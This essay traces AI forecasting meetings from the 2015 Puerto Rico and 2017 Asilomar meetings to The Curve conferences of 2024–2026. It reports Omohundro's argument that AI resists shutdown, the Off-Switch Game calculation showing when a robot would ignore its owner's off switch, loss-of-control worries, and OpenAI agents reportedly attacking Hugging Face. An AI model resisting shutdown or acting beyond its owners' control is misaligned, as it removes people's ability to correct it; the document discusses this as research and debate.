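It is too early to judge the 50 per cent dates for human-level AI, which run from 2040 to 2068, or the AGI-09 median of 2045 for Nobel-quality science. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's proposed proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, that would be a strong sign that 2045 is too late. The AI@50 voters who said "never" cannot be proved right, and surveys have moved steadily away from that answer.

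AI researchers in general have moved towards the AGI attendees' view. The attendees' median was 2040 in 2012, and the mainstream date was 2042 in 2024. The conferences probably had little to do with this. The mainstream date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, although the AGI conference met every year. It then moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, just after the release of ChatGPT. If human-level AI arrives around 2040, the AGI attendees will have named the date a decade before their colleagues, although nearly half of them expected copies of human brains to contribute to it. If the researchers who say that AGI is already here are right, the attendees' median was at least 14 years too late.

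## The Future of Life Institute's meetings in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute brought leading AI researchers together with members of the singularity community at two invitation-only meetings, in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had founded the institute, a Boston charity, in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn and three others. The institute's supporters credit the meetings with making AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing harm, a respectable research subject.

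### Puerto Rico

The first meeting ran from 2 to 5 January in San Juan. The organisers made it public only after it was over, according to the forum post *Slides online from The Future of AI*. They admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people would speak freely. The programme, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), and many of the slides are public, but the discussions are not, so outsiders cannot tell who gave what date for human-level machines.

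The caption to the group photograph names 79 people. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, sat on the organising committee with all three founders of DeepMind. Thomas Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, the presidents of the main American and international AI associations, attended. So did Google's general counsel and the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI at the end of that year.

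Members of the singularity community also attended, including Vinge, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom and Sandberg, along with Michael Vassar, who had run the Singularity Institute, and Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University. The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) include Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, DeepMind's first big investor. Kurzweil does not appear in the biographies or the photograph.

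Nine of the 17 talks were about human-level machine intelligence or what would follow it. The Singularity Summit had given a smaller share of its talks to machine intelligence and its dangers in every year after 2007. One session was about whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks, and Vinge and Yudkowsky joined the panel. The other talks were about jobs and the law, and the afternoons were free for small groups to talk on the beach.

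### The open letter

On 11 January the institute published an open letter that more than 70 researchers had already signed, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University. Tallinn had co-founded CSER, which helped pay for the meeting. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", by which they meant systems that do what people want. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

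The letter opens with the field's successes in tasks such as speech recognition and translation, and describes possible benefits before it turns to "pitfalls". It contains no forecast and does not mention superintelligence, extinction or the singularity. As a precedent, it cites a panel on long-term AI that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence set up in 2008. Selman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who chaired that panel, also sat on the Puerto Rico committee.

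The organisers of the Puerto Rico meeting gave most of the programme to the long-term future but left it out of their 2015 open letter. Researchers could sign the letter without any view on when human-level machines would arrive, whereas those who spoke at the Singularity Summit, which put the future first, risked appearing to endorse Kurzweil. Yann LeCun of Facebook, who thinks fears of a machine takeover are misplaced, signed the letter, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Hawking and Ben Goertzel. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine reprinted it later in 2015, and the total is now 11,251.

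A longer document, which appeared as the article *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave examples of the research the signatories had in mind. Besides economics and law, it set out four problems for computer scientists:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its specification.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification does not also do harm, because the specification left something out.
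- Security means keeping out people who would tamper with the system.
- Control means being able to correct or stop a system after it has started running.

An engineer building a self-driving car would recognise all four problems. The document's long-term section applied the same four headings to machines far more capable than people, and that section did discuss an intelligence explosion. A reader could accept the car problems first and then ask whether they get harder as the machine becomes more capable. Yudkowsky had been trying to interest computer scientists in much the same questions since about 2000, under the name "Friendly AI".

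### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January the institute announced that Musk would give $10 million for research. He said he was acting because so many leading researchers had called AI safety important (quoted in Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). He had already warned about AI in public in 2014, and CSER already listed him as an adviser, so the letter did not persuade him of the danger. It showed him that there were respectable people to fund.

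The institute soon invited proposals for a first round of about $6 million in grants. In March, Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 teams had applied, asking for a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July the institute named 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a lower total of $6.5 million, perhaps because some teams eventually received less than the panel had recommended.

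The extra money came from Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 after deciding that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. Its contribution also solved a problem with Musk's money, which had to go out at $2 million a year for three years, so any shorter project would have left some of it unspent later.

Open Philanthropy praised the institute but criticized parts of the process. It found fewer very strong proposals than the institute had suggested. Reviewers advised finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong teams from leading universities withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this was part of the reason the winners included too little work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. That was a serious gap, since companies used deep learning to build the systems that people now worry about.

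### What five grants led to

Stuart Russell received $342,727 for work on machines that learn what people want by watching what they do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. In 2016, he and colleagues at Berkeley published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which other researchers have cited many hundreds of times. They then published *The Off-Switch Game*, which answers Omohundro's argument that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off.

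Suppose a robot is meant to serve its owner but is unsure what she wants. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that an action is worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and lets her switch it off when she dislikes the idea, the bad outcome is worth 0 instead of −10, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting her control the switch.

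The result holds only if the robot is uncertain of its goal and its owner judges well. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by asking, so Omohundro's argument applies to it again. If the owner makes the right decision with probability q, waiting for her is worth 10q − 4, which is less than 2 when q is below 0.6. A robot that thinks its owner is often wrong should ignore her, and a very capable robot might often think so.

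*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy and smaller support from the Future of Life Institute.

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, won a grant for a project on how machines could learn human values. By January 2017 he was at OpenAI. That June he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people compared pairs of short video clips and a program learned its goal from their choices. The grant deserves little of the credit for the paper, because OpenAI was paying his salary by then. Companies later used the method to train chatbots, and thousands of papers cite the paper. Christiano later founded a nonprofit for AI safety research.

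**Katja Grace** used her grant for AI Impacts, which had set out to estimate when machines would be able to do almost anything a person can. AI Impacts began surveying AI researchers in 2016. Of the five grants, hers had the most direct effect on how people estimate when this will happen.

Nick Bostrom received $1.5 million, about a fifth of the round, for a research centre on AI policy shared between Oxford and Cambridge. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the grant would make his Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute of its kind. The political scientist Allan Dafoe built an AI governance group there, which won funding in the Future of Life Institute's second round in 2018 and later became independent. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024, but most of the people who had worked on AI there continued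 elsewhere.

Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, received $88,050 for a summer school. The programme also supported a workshop he organised at a large machine-learning conference in 2016, which Open Philanthropy thought had helped the field grow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-wrote that year, described accidents that ordinary learning systems might cause, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase it had not been told to avoid. It became one of the field's most cited papers. Steinhardt is now a professor at Berkeley and still works on AI safety.

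These five are among the best-known recipients, so they make the programme look better than it was. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gives a fairer sample, although Open Philanthropy had helped to fund the programme. Its reviewer thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that another nine were promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good by careful calculation, who would probably have done similar work anyway. He suspected the same of some of the six projects on policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy also worried that some academics had relabelled existing work as safety research. By then, by the institute's count, grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or attended 87 workshops.

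### Asilomar and the 23 principles

The second meeting ran from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, after a two-day workshop for grant winners. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on limits for experiments that combined the DNA of different species, and scientists often cite that meeting as a model of a profession regulating itself.

The guests were more prominent this time. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had also spoken at the last Singularity Summit. Kurzweil spoke this time, between Hassabis and LeCun. Several guests later opposed one another. Amodei and Jack Clark left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever, who also attended, voted as members of OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November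 2023.

The organisers had collected existing reports on AI and condensed them into a list of principles, which they revised after a survey of the guests. At Asilomar, small groups argued over the wording and sometimes produced several versions of the same principle. The organisers then polled everyone on every version and kept those with at least 90 per cent support. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure.

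Twenty-three principles survived. Five are about research, thirteen about ethics and values, and five about "longer-term issues". The last five contain nearly everything the guests agreed on about superintelligence:

| Principle | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Capability caution | Avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, since there is no consensus |
| Importance | Plan for advanced AI as a possibly profound change in the history of life |
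| Risks | Match efforts against catastrophic or existential risks to their expected impact |
| Recursive self-improvement | Put strict controls on systems designed to improve or copy themselves |
| Common good | Develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity |

None of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives a date for the arrival of human-level machines. Such a prediction would probably not have won the support of 90 per cent of attendees, who included both Kurzweil and LeCun. The Capability Caution principle avoids this disagreement by advising people not to rule anything out. The fourth of these principles covers Good's intelligence explosion, but only as something to control if anyone builds it.

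The 90 per cent rule also does not show that any guest accepted all 23 principles, since a different tenth of the guests could have rejected each one. Signatures are better evidence of agreement with the whole list. There are now 5,720, including 1,797 from researchers in AI or robotics. Musk, Hassabis, Sutskever, Amodei, LeCun, Bengio, Russell and Yudkowsky signed.

### What people did with the principles

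In 2018 the California legislature adopted a resolution supporting the principles, and its *ACR 96* (2023) lists all 23 again. Both are concurrent resolutions, which express an opinion and are not binding.

The evidence from companies is weaker. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to avoid a competitive race that leaves no time for safety precautions, which is very close to the principle called "race avoidance". Altman, Amodei and Sutskever had all been at Asilomar, but the charter does not mention the meeting, and OpenAI's leaders had worried about races since 2015. The principle has not restrained the people who signed it. Musk (xAI), Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence) and Amodei (Anthropic) have since led rival companies.

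There is better evidence that the earlier letter changed a research agenda. A programme director at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of university computer science, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for wording like that in the institute's call for proposals, and the foundation included some in its own call. Open Philanthropy, which reports this, says it had no specific evidence of a link to a military programme on explainable AI that began at about the same time.

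The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles*, a later page on its policy work, calls the principles "formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts". Similar phrases in other codes would not show whether the principles had this influence, because nearly anyone drafting a code for AI would include safety, privacy and shared benefit.

### Criticisms and answers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, enjoyed the 2017 conference as a guest, but he called most of the principles "generic platitudes" in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). A moderator at his table led a clear discussion to an obvious answer, while his girlfriend told him that people at other tables nearly came to blows. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who also attended, partly defended the principles in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could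 Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, saying that setting standards is much harder in a field with "no cohesive identity". This explains why the principles are vague but doesn't make them more useful to an engineer or a regulator.

Alexander also noticed that most guests were American or European. When they discussed how to prevent an arms race in AI, they realised that they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, who would have to take part in any agreement. Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu attended, but he was one of well over a hundred guests. The institute later published the principles in Chinese and Russian, among other languages, and let anyone sign them, though outsiders had had no part in writing them.

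The first meeting was even narrower, with one woman among its 17 speakers. By 2017 the organisers had invited people who worked on harms AI was already causing, including Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker, and representatives of the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. Crawford and Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute later that year to study such harms.

The most substantial criticism came from Dan Weld, a signatory and computer scientist at the University of Washington. He accepted the logic of the principle on capability caution but disliked what it implied. He thought talk of superhuman machines distracted people from nearer and probably larger problems, such as lost jobs or a terrorist programming an AI to kill. The institute published his objection on its website alongside a contrasting view from Roman Yampolskiy, who had written about confining AI. Yampolskiy compared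 AI safety to cryptography, where one plans for the worst case. He argued that if AI turns out to be less capable than feared, people will still be in great shape.

Yampolskiy's argument works if preparation takes few resources, whereas Weld worried about the attention it would take up. The grants suggest that preparation took little money. The $7 million also paid for studies of jobs, autonomous weapons and the law, and even the full amount was tiny compared with what companies were spending on AI. The grants do not show whether newspapers and politicians, who can follow only a few stories at once, focused on the wrong one.

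The institute no longer limits itself to statements that nearly everyone can sign. In 2023 it called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The 2025 statement has more than 134,000 signatures, far more than the 2015 letter.

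### Did the meetings make AI safety respectable?

The timing partly fits. The first large grants, Russell's centre and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* all followed Puerto Rico within two years. But the change had begun earlier. In May 2014, Russell, Tegmark, Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek warned in a British newspaper that people were not taking AI seriously enough. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared that July and became a bestseller. DeepMind's founders had also obtained a safety board from Google as part of the sale. The forum post about the Puerto Rico slides predicted that 2015 would be "another" extraordinary year for such concerns, which implies that there had already been one.

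The record here is fuller than for most conferences and includes the letter, Musk's stated reason for giving, the list of grants and the approach from the National Science Foundation. Open Philanthropy's reviewer thought that some of the projects would probably not have happened otherwise, but he had little confidence in this because nobody at Open Philanthropy had evaluated them in depth. Most of this evidence comes from the organisers or their fellow funder, but the sums and signatures are easy to check.

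Progress in deep learning is the strongest rival explanation. After 2012 neural networks improved rapidly at recognising images and speech, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. These advances would have made questions about very capable machines harder to dismiss even without an open letter. DeepMind and OpenAI would probably have hired safety researchers anyway, since Legg had worried about the subject for years and OpenAI's founders gave safety as a reason for starting the company. The grant programme also funded very little deep learning research, so the companies' work in that field owed little to it. The meetings probably mattered more in universities, where a young researcher needs a grant and a supervisor's approval. Without them the subject might have taken a few more years to become acceptable there.

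Bostrom's book could persuade individual readers, but they couldn't learn from it what their colleagues thought. Alexander retells a story from one of the Asilomar talks about a postdoctoral researcher who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. A public list of eminent signatories is a good remedy for such secrecy, but one list had not been enough, since speakers were still urging the audience to break the "taboo" in 2017, two years after the letter. Alexander also thought the meeting had made everyone believe that everyone agreed on the value of the research, whether or not they did. If he was right, some of the field's new respectability came from politeness, at least until grants and jobs gave people better reasons to stay.

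## The Curve, 2024 to 2026

Jack Clark, Helen Toner and Scott Alexander all went to Asilomar in 2017. In October 2026 they were listed as speakers at The Curve, a yearly weekend conference in Berkeley, California, about how fast AI will advance and what people should do about it. By then Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, and Toner ran the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute in Washington.

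According to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025), 220 people attended the first Curve in 2024. That meeting partly inspired the institute, which has organised the conference since then. Manifund, a nonprofit that mostly funds AI safety projects, co-hosted the 2025 conference.

### Who gets in and who pays

The Curve meets at Lighthaven, a cluster of houses converted into small conference spaces, many the size of a living room. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, Eli Pariser put the 2025 attendance at about 350, 100 more than the institute had planned for. He wrote that the average age was in the mid-thirties, but that many of the most powerful people there were in their late twenties.

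People apply or are invited, and the organisers try to mix views, professions and degrees of influence. They also look for certain qualities in everyone, and the first one listed in the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve* is the expectation that AI will be a transformative technology. This criterion works like the cut-off in the invented conference poll above, except that the organisers announce it. Attendees can still disagree, because someone who thinks AI will matter about as much as electricity can meet it.

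In 2026 an individual ticket cost between $450 and $1,200, depending on when the guest bought it, and a supporter's ticket cost up to $6,000. The Golden Gate Institute for AI offered discounts to people who could not pay. For what seems to be the 2025 meeting, it also offered sponsors one package at $80,000, three at $40,000 and four at $20,000, which would have brought in $280,000 if all eight sold. Each package included a session on the programme, and the most expensive included one on the main stage. It is unclear who bought the packages.

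### From two camps to Washington

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and puts the chance of disaster above one half, recalls in *bending the curve* that the 2024 meeting was billed as "doomers vs. accelerationists". The two sides debated each other and took part in a simulation of a future crisis. Some guests still argued that AI would matter less than the internet. Many of the guests had just fought over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed that autumn.

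The podcaster Nathan Labenz said the 2024 meeting "did not feel like an awkward Thanksgiving". Such praise comes mainly from the institute's advertisement for the next meeting, which was unlikely to include negative comments.

In 2025 the main division was between San Francisco and Washington. Former Biden advisers and Trump advisers shared a session, the congressman Sam Liccardo gave an interview, and the head of a national teachers' union gave a talk. A volunteer who helped run the rooms wrote in *reflections on the curve 2025* (2025) that most talks either told policy people what AI could do or showed technical people how complicated policy is. He had expected the policy people to be out of touch but found that they were not.

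According to Pariser, the fullest room that year was for an interview with Joe Allen. Allen strongly opposes transhumanism, which he covers for Steve Bannon's programme War Room.

Mowshowitz mixes reporting with his own opinions, so only part of his account is evidence of what people said at The Curve. From a session on White House policy, he reports a participant's view that America could lose its lead in AI by running short of electricity, failing to attract talent or selling off its advantage in chips. He then adds his own opinion that the government seemed determined to do all three.

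The third meeting, on 2–4 October 2026, came less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, whose chief policy officer was on the speakers' list. Pariser (2026) reports in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* that an AI lab leader said the incident had substantially increased his concern that the labs would lose control of their systems. More than 1,300 employees and leaders of the top labs had already signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development.

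Pariser sensed dread "bordering on panic" beneath the friendliness. Mowshowitz also found people terrified, but he thought they were more hopeful than in 2025, because lab employees were alarmed and politicians had begun to listen. Both were giving their impressions of the mood, and Mowshowitz had been urging people to feel alarmed for years.

### What people said about dates

At the 2025 meeting, most people expected AI progress to speed up. Pariser wrote that attendees generally thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, was perhaps a few years away and perhaps much longer. A senior lab official said that AI already wrote 90 per cent of the code at one leading company. Another participant told Pariser that the figure was misleading, because the labs know better than anyone how to adapt the models to their own work.

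In the closing speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared people to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds that this time the shapes are real creatures. He said AI was not yet improving itself, but was already improving "bits of the next AI" with less and less direction. A couple of years earlier it had only made programmers slightly faster, and a couple of years before that it had been useless for AI development. He gave no date, but asked where the next year or two would lead. Three points are weak evidence of a trend, but Clark had an inside view of one of the companies where it was happening.

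Nathan Lambert, who trains language models at the Allen Institute for AI, was more cautious in Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve*. He expected that in three to seven years AI would do the whole job of a research engineer, who turns a scientist's idea into a working experiment. He did not expect it to replace the scientist within five to ten years. He argued that to replace a worker, a machine has to outperform that worker assisted by the same machine, which is much harder than outperforming the worker alone. He also expected progress to slow as the systems became more complicated, and was confident that there would be no singularity.

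Lambert noticed that almost everyone at the conference was sure general AI was coming soon and that nobody was discussing how the models work. Many debates followed the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. In it, AI automates the work of engineers, then of researchers, and then becomes superintelligent. Guests argued about when each step would happen, and seldom about whether it would.

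A year later the predicted dates were closer. A panel on stopping recursive self-improvement began with a scenario for 2027 in which AI agents write most of the code early in the year, run most of the experiments by the middle, and set the research agenda by the end, without anyone deciding to hand over control. Most of the people Pariser spoke to seemed to accept this, and thought the cycle of self-improvement would begin in earnest within three to six months unless something changed. Another panel assumed that clearly superhuman AI would be in use by the third quarter of 2027.

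Toner, a careful speaker, changed her view considerably between her 2025 and 2026 talks. In 2025 she argued that AI might always be "jagged", excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. In 2026 she still thought machines might never learn to braid a child's hair, but doubted that this would matter much. She described a "minimum viable superintelligence", an AI that works alone for long periods, keeps learning, and assigns work to many copies of itself. Remarking that "long timelines aren't what they used to be," she said she thought it might be five to ten years away and would need no extraordinary breakthrough.

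### The pin boards

Guests also recorded their forecasts by sticking pins in boards. Mowshowitz estimated the medians for 2025 and revisited some of them a year later.

| Event | Median guess in 2025 | Mowshowitz's view in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-person company worth $1 billion | 2026 | Close; a two-person company has passed it |
| AI writes 90% of code | 2028 | About 50%, or over 90% counting discarded code |
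| AI does 90% of remote work more cheaply than people | 2031 | – |
| AI makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | 2032 | Already happened |
| US economy grows more than 10% in a year | 2038 | – |
| Most cars on US roads have no human driver | 2041 | – |

His verdict on the Nobel-worthy discovery is based on OpenAI's mathematical results, including the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and is worth little until mathematicians have checked those results.

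Pin boards are a poor way to poll people, since everyone can see the earlier votes. On one board, guests rated AI's importance on a scale where 8 is about as big as the internet, 9 as big as fire or farming, and 10 as big as the rise of the human species. Most chose 10. Mowshowitz remarked that only one person had gone as low as 8, but the person who set up the board replied that this pin was an example showing people how to vote, so no guest had rated AI that low.

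In 2026 the average fell by 0.23 points, and at least five pins were in the high 8s. Mowshowitz called the drop backsliding, but it more likely came from a change in the guests, since he also complained that the more senior people now attending were less well informed.

On a new board, most guests expected AI to train a better successor by itself within two years, and many expected it within six months. Mowshowitz could not see how this fitted with rating AI "only a 9". His objection is reasonable, because on Good's reasoning, anyone who expected machines to take over their own improvement by 2028 would have to expect a larger change than farming brought. Perhaps some guests expected improvements to get harder to find.

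### How to slow it down

In the panel that began with the 2027 scenario, the speaker also quoted Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, and reminded the audience of Good's condition that the machine be docile.

One panellist proposed barring labs from using a new model in their own research until it had been public for some months. Labs use their newest model to help build the next one, so the wait would lengthen each development cycle. But lawmakers would have to define which research counts, and there is no obvious place to draw the line, because AI already writes code, monitors experiments and sometimes suggests them. Many guests also feared that China would reach human-level AI first.

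Two debaters agreed that either too little or too much regulation could leave one lab or government with overwhelming power. One wanted Congress to pass a law urgently. The other preferred legal liability, with a shared insurer that all the labs would have to join, giving each a reason to watch the others. Pariser thought insurance would act too slowly, because legal risk took more than fifteen years to reach social media companies.

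### Kapoor and Kokotajlo

In 2025 Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, met Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and the lead author of *AI 2027*. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Kapoor wrote with his colleague Arvind Narayanan, was published in the same month as Kokotajlo's scenario. It argued that AI would change the world about as gradually as electricity or the internet did. The session lasted three hours, according to *A Coalition For The Future* by Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute.

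Pariser reports that both men thought the coding tasks AI could do alone might quadruple in size within a year. They also thought revenue would keep growing exponentially in 2026, perhaps to $60–70 billion. Both saw a wide gap between what AI does in a lab and what people use it for, but they disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor's side thought was a long way off, if it ever happened.

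Five weeks later the two camps published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work alone at least as well as the best people, and so can do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within ten years.

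They thought AI might beat human experts on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028 but might still fail to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website in 2029. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, and his co-authors Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave 2033 and 2035. All three had moved their dates two to four years later since April, which supports Mowshowitz's impression that early forecasts were moving later in 2025.

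The disagreement is about what limits progress. If AI did nine tenths of a year's research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the year's work would take about five weeks. Research would be ten times faster, and it could speed up further only if AI took over some of the remaining tenth. The *AI 2027* team expects machines to take over that tenth as well. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* puts the start of the self-improvement loop two to ten years away. Kapoor and Narayanan think the slow part is outside the lab, in trying systems out in the world and learning from their mistakes, and that it is much larger than a tenth. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, which most of the 2026 guests expect by 2028.

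Everyone on both sides thought that in early 2029 AI would not be able to discover new science independently. If the Navier–Stokes proof survives scrutiny, even those who expected fast progress underestimated it on this point.

The session contributed to the essay but did not start it. In July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini had attended a two-day workshop at CSET, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the group together and wrote the first draft from conversations at The Curve, at CSET and elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues published it on 12 November. Without The Curve they would probably have written something similar a little later.

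They also promised to develop measures that would show early which future is coming. It is unclear whether they have finished any. Kapoor and Kokotajlo appeared together again on a live edition of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology has explained why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find, and an agreement about the next three years does not provide one.

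### Forecasters with their hands on the machine

Vinge and Kurzweil predicted technology that other people would have to build, whereas many forecasters at The Curve work for the companies building it. The 2026 list included Clark and four Anthropic colleagues, including chief scientist Jared Kaplan, as well as researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Clark told the 2025 audience that the labs were "putting our money down on this prediction", with tens of billions of dollars spent on computers for training AI that year and hundreds of billions expected the next.

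Van Lente's idea of a promise that becomes a requirement fits this case better than it fits any earlier conference. If Clark's company believes AI will soon do much of its research, it buys computers and reorganises its work on that assumption, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. The company also has investors who need to believe the forecast. Clark knows more than an outsider but also has more reason to be optimistic about speed, and listeners cannot easily tell whether his forecast reflects his knowledge or his optimism.

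Others at the conference advise governments or serve in them. Dean Ball came in 2024 as a think-tank researcher, and by the 2025 meeting he had worked in the White House science office, according to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions*. Ben Buchanan had been President Biden's special adviser on AI. The institute's announced speakers for 2026 included Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, and two members of Congress. Unlike at the Extropians' conferences, people who hear forecasts at The Curve may go on to draft government rules.

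### Speaking without names

In 2026 most of the conference ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners use what they hear but not reveal who said it or whom the speaker works for. The Curve had always held some sessions under the rule, and in the 2026 announcement the organizers still promised only a separate track for them. Mowshowitz says the whole event defaulted to the rule because AI had become such serious business. He had an AI model check that his own account complied. Speakers could still agree to be named, as Toner apparently did.

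The rule probably led to some frank admissions. A friend of Pariser's at a major lab heard a rival's plan for keeping AI under control and found it "basically the same as ours". The friend said that each had a plan for the next 14 months, but nobody had a reasonable one for afterwards. An employee would be unlikely to say that under their own name while their company was raising money.

But readers can't weigh such a remark without knowing who made it, since "a friend who works at a major lab" could be the head of a safety team or a new recruit. If Pariser and Mowshowitz each quote an alarmed insider, outsiders can't tell whether both are quoting the same person. An anonymous forecaster also never has to explain a missed date. Goertzel can be held to his nine-year forecast because he made it under his own name.

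The rule also hides less than it might. The Future of Life Institute kept journalists out of its 2015 Puerto Rico conference altogether, while The Curve admits them through the same application process as everyone else and gives them a badge. Outsiders know the mood at The Curve in some detail but have no means of checking it.

Mowshowitz skipped the talks on the future in 2026, partly because he thought people who know something new are not free to share it. If he is right, the anonymity did little to bring new information into the talks where it mattered most.

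### A summit for investors

On 12 November 2026, founders and investors met across the bay in San Francisco for the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, a twice-yearly event run by the newsletter Newcomer that is also invitation-only. Ordinary tickets cost $1,299, founders' tickets $199, and tickets for lawyers, consultants and others selling services $2,999, according to Newcomer's *Emmett Shear + Founders of Simile, SambaNova & WorkOS to Lead Discussions*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, withdrew because the company was about to go public.

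The talk was mostly about the cost of computing power, open models that anyone can run, and what Jensen Huang's resignation from NVIDIA would do to the industry. In a spot poll, 80 per cent of respondents thought AI was in a bubble that would deflate the next year or later. Newcomer also reports almost unanimous optimism about Anthropic's share sale, but gives no sample size for these figures. The two answers are compatible, since an investor can expect prices to fall eventually and still hope to make money first.

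The bubble poll does not contradict the pins at Lighthaven either, because it was about prices, and few at the summit doubted the scale of the opportunity. Railway shares collapsed in the nineteenth century, but people kept using the railways. The investors' main question was who would still be making money in two years, while many guests at The Curve were worried about whether people would still be in charge.

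The organisers posted Newcomer's *13 Videos from CVAI*, with every conversation on stage and the speakers' names, so old predictions are easier to revisit. In 2025 the audience voted Perplexity, a search company, the most popular company to bet against, and in 2026 its chief executive came back to tell them they had been wrong. One founder, Qasar Younis, also noticed the selection effect. He compared local venture capitalists to the artificial data that developers sometimes use to train AI, which helps but can produce "really weird outcomes".

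Newcomer's *Dario Amodei, Ali Ghodsi & Nikesh Arora to Speak* (2026), the organiser's advertisement for Cerebral Valley, claims that guests have raised rounds of $100 million or more through people they met there, and that Ali Ghodsi of the software company Databricks bought a start-up worth over $1 billion "out of our first event". It names no investors for the funding rounds, but somebody could check the purchase through its contracts and filings.

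### What can be traced to The Curve

The joint essay is the best-documented product of The Curve, though its acknowledgement also credits CSET. Another product is the Golden Gate Institute, whose main visible achievement so far has been organizing further meetings of The Curve.

Clark's speech spread furthest. He published it in his newsletter about a week later, and within days the journalist Mathew Ingram discussed it in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (Ingram, 2025) for readers who had not been there. Clark already had a large readership and would have found another platform. He had also told his listeners to talk to people outside such gatherings, so he wanted a wider debate, though one article doesn't show that the speech changed any minds.

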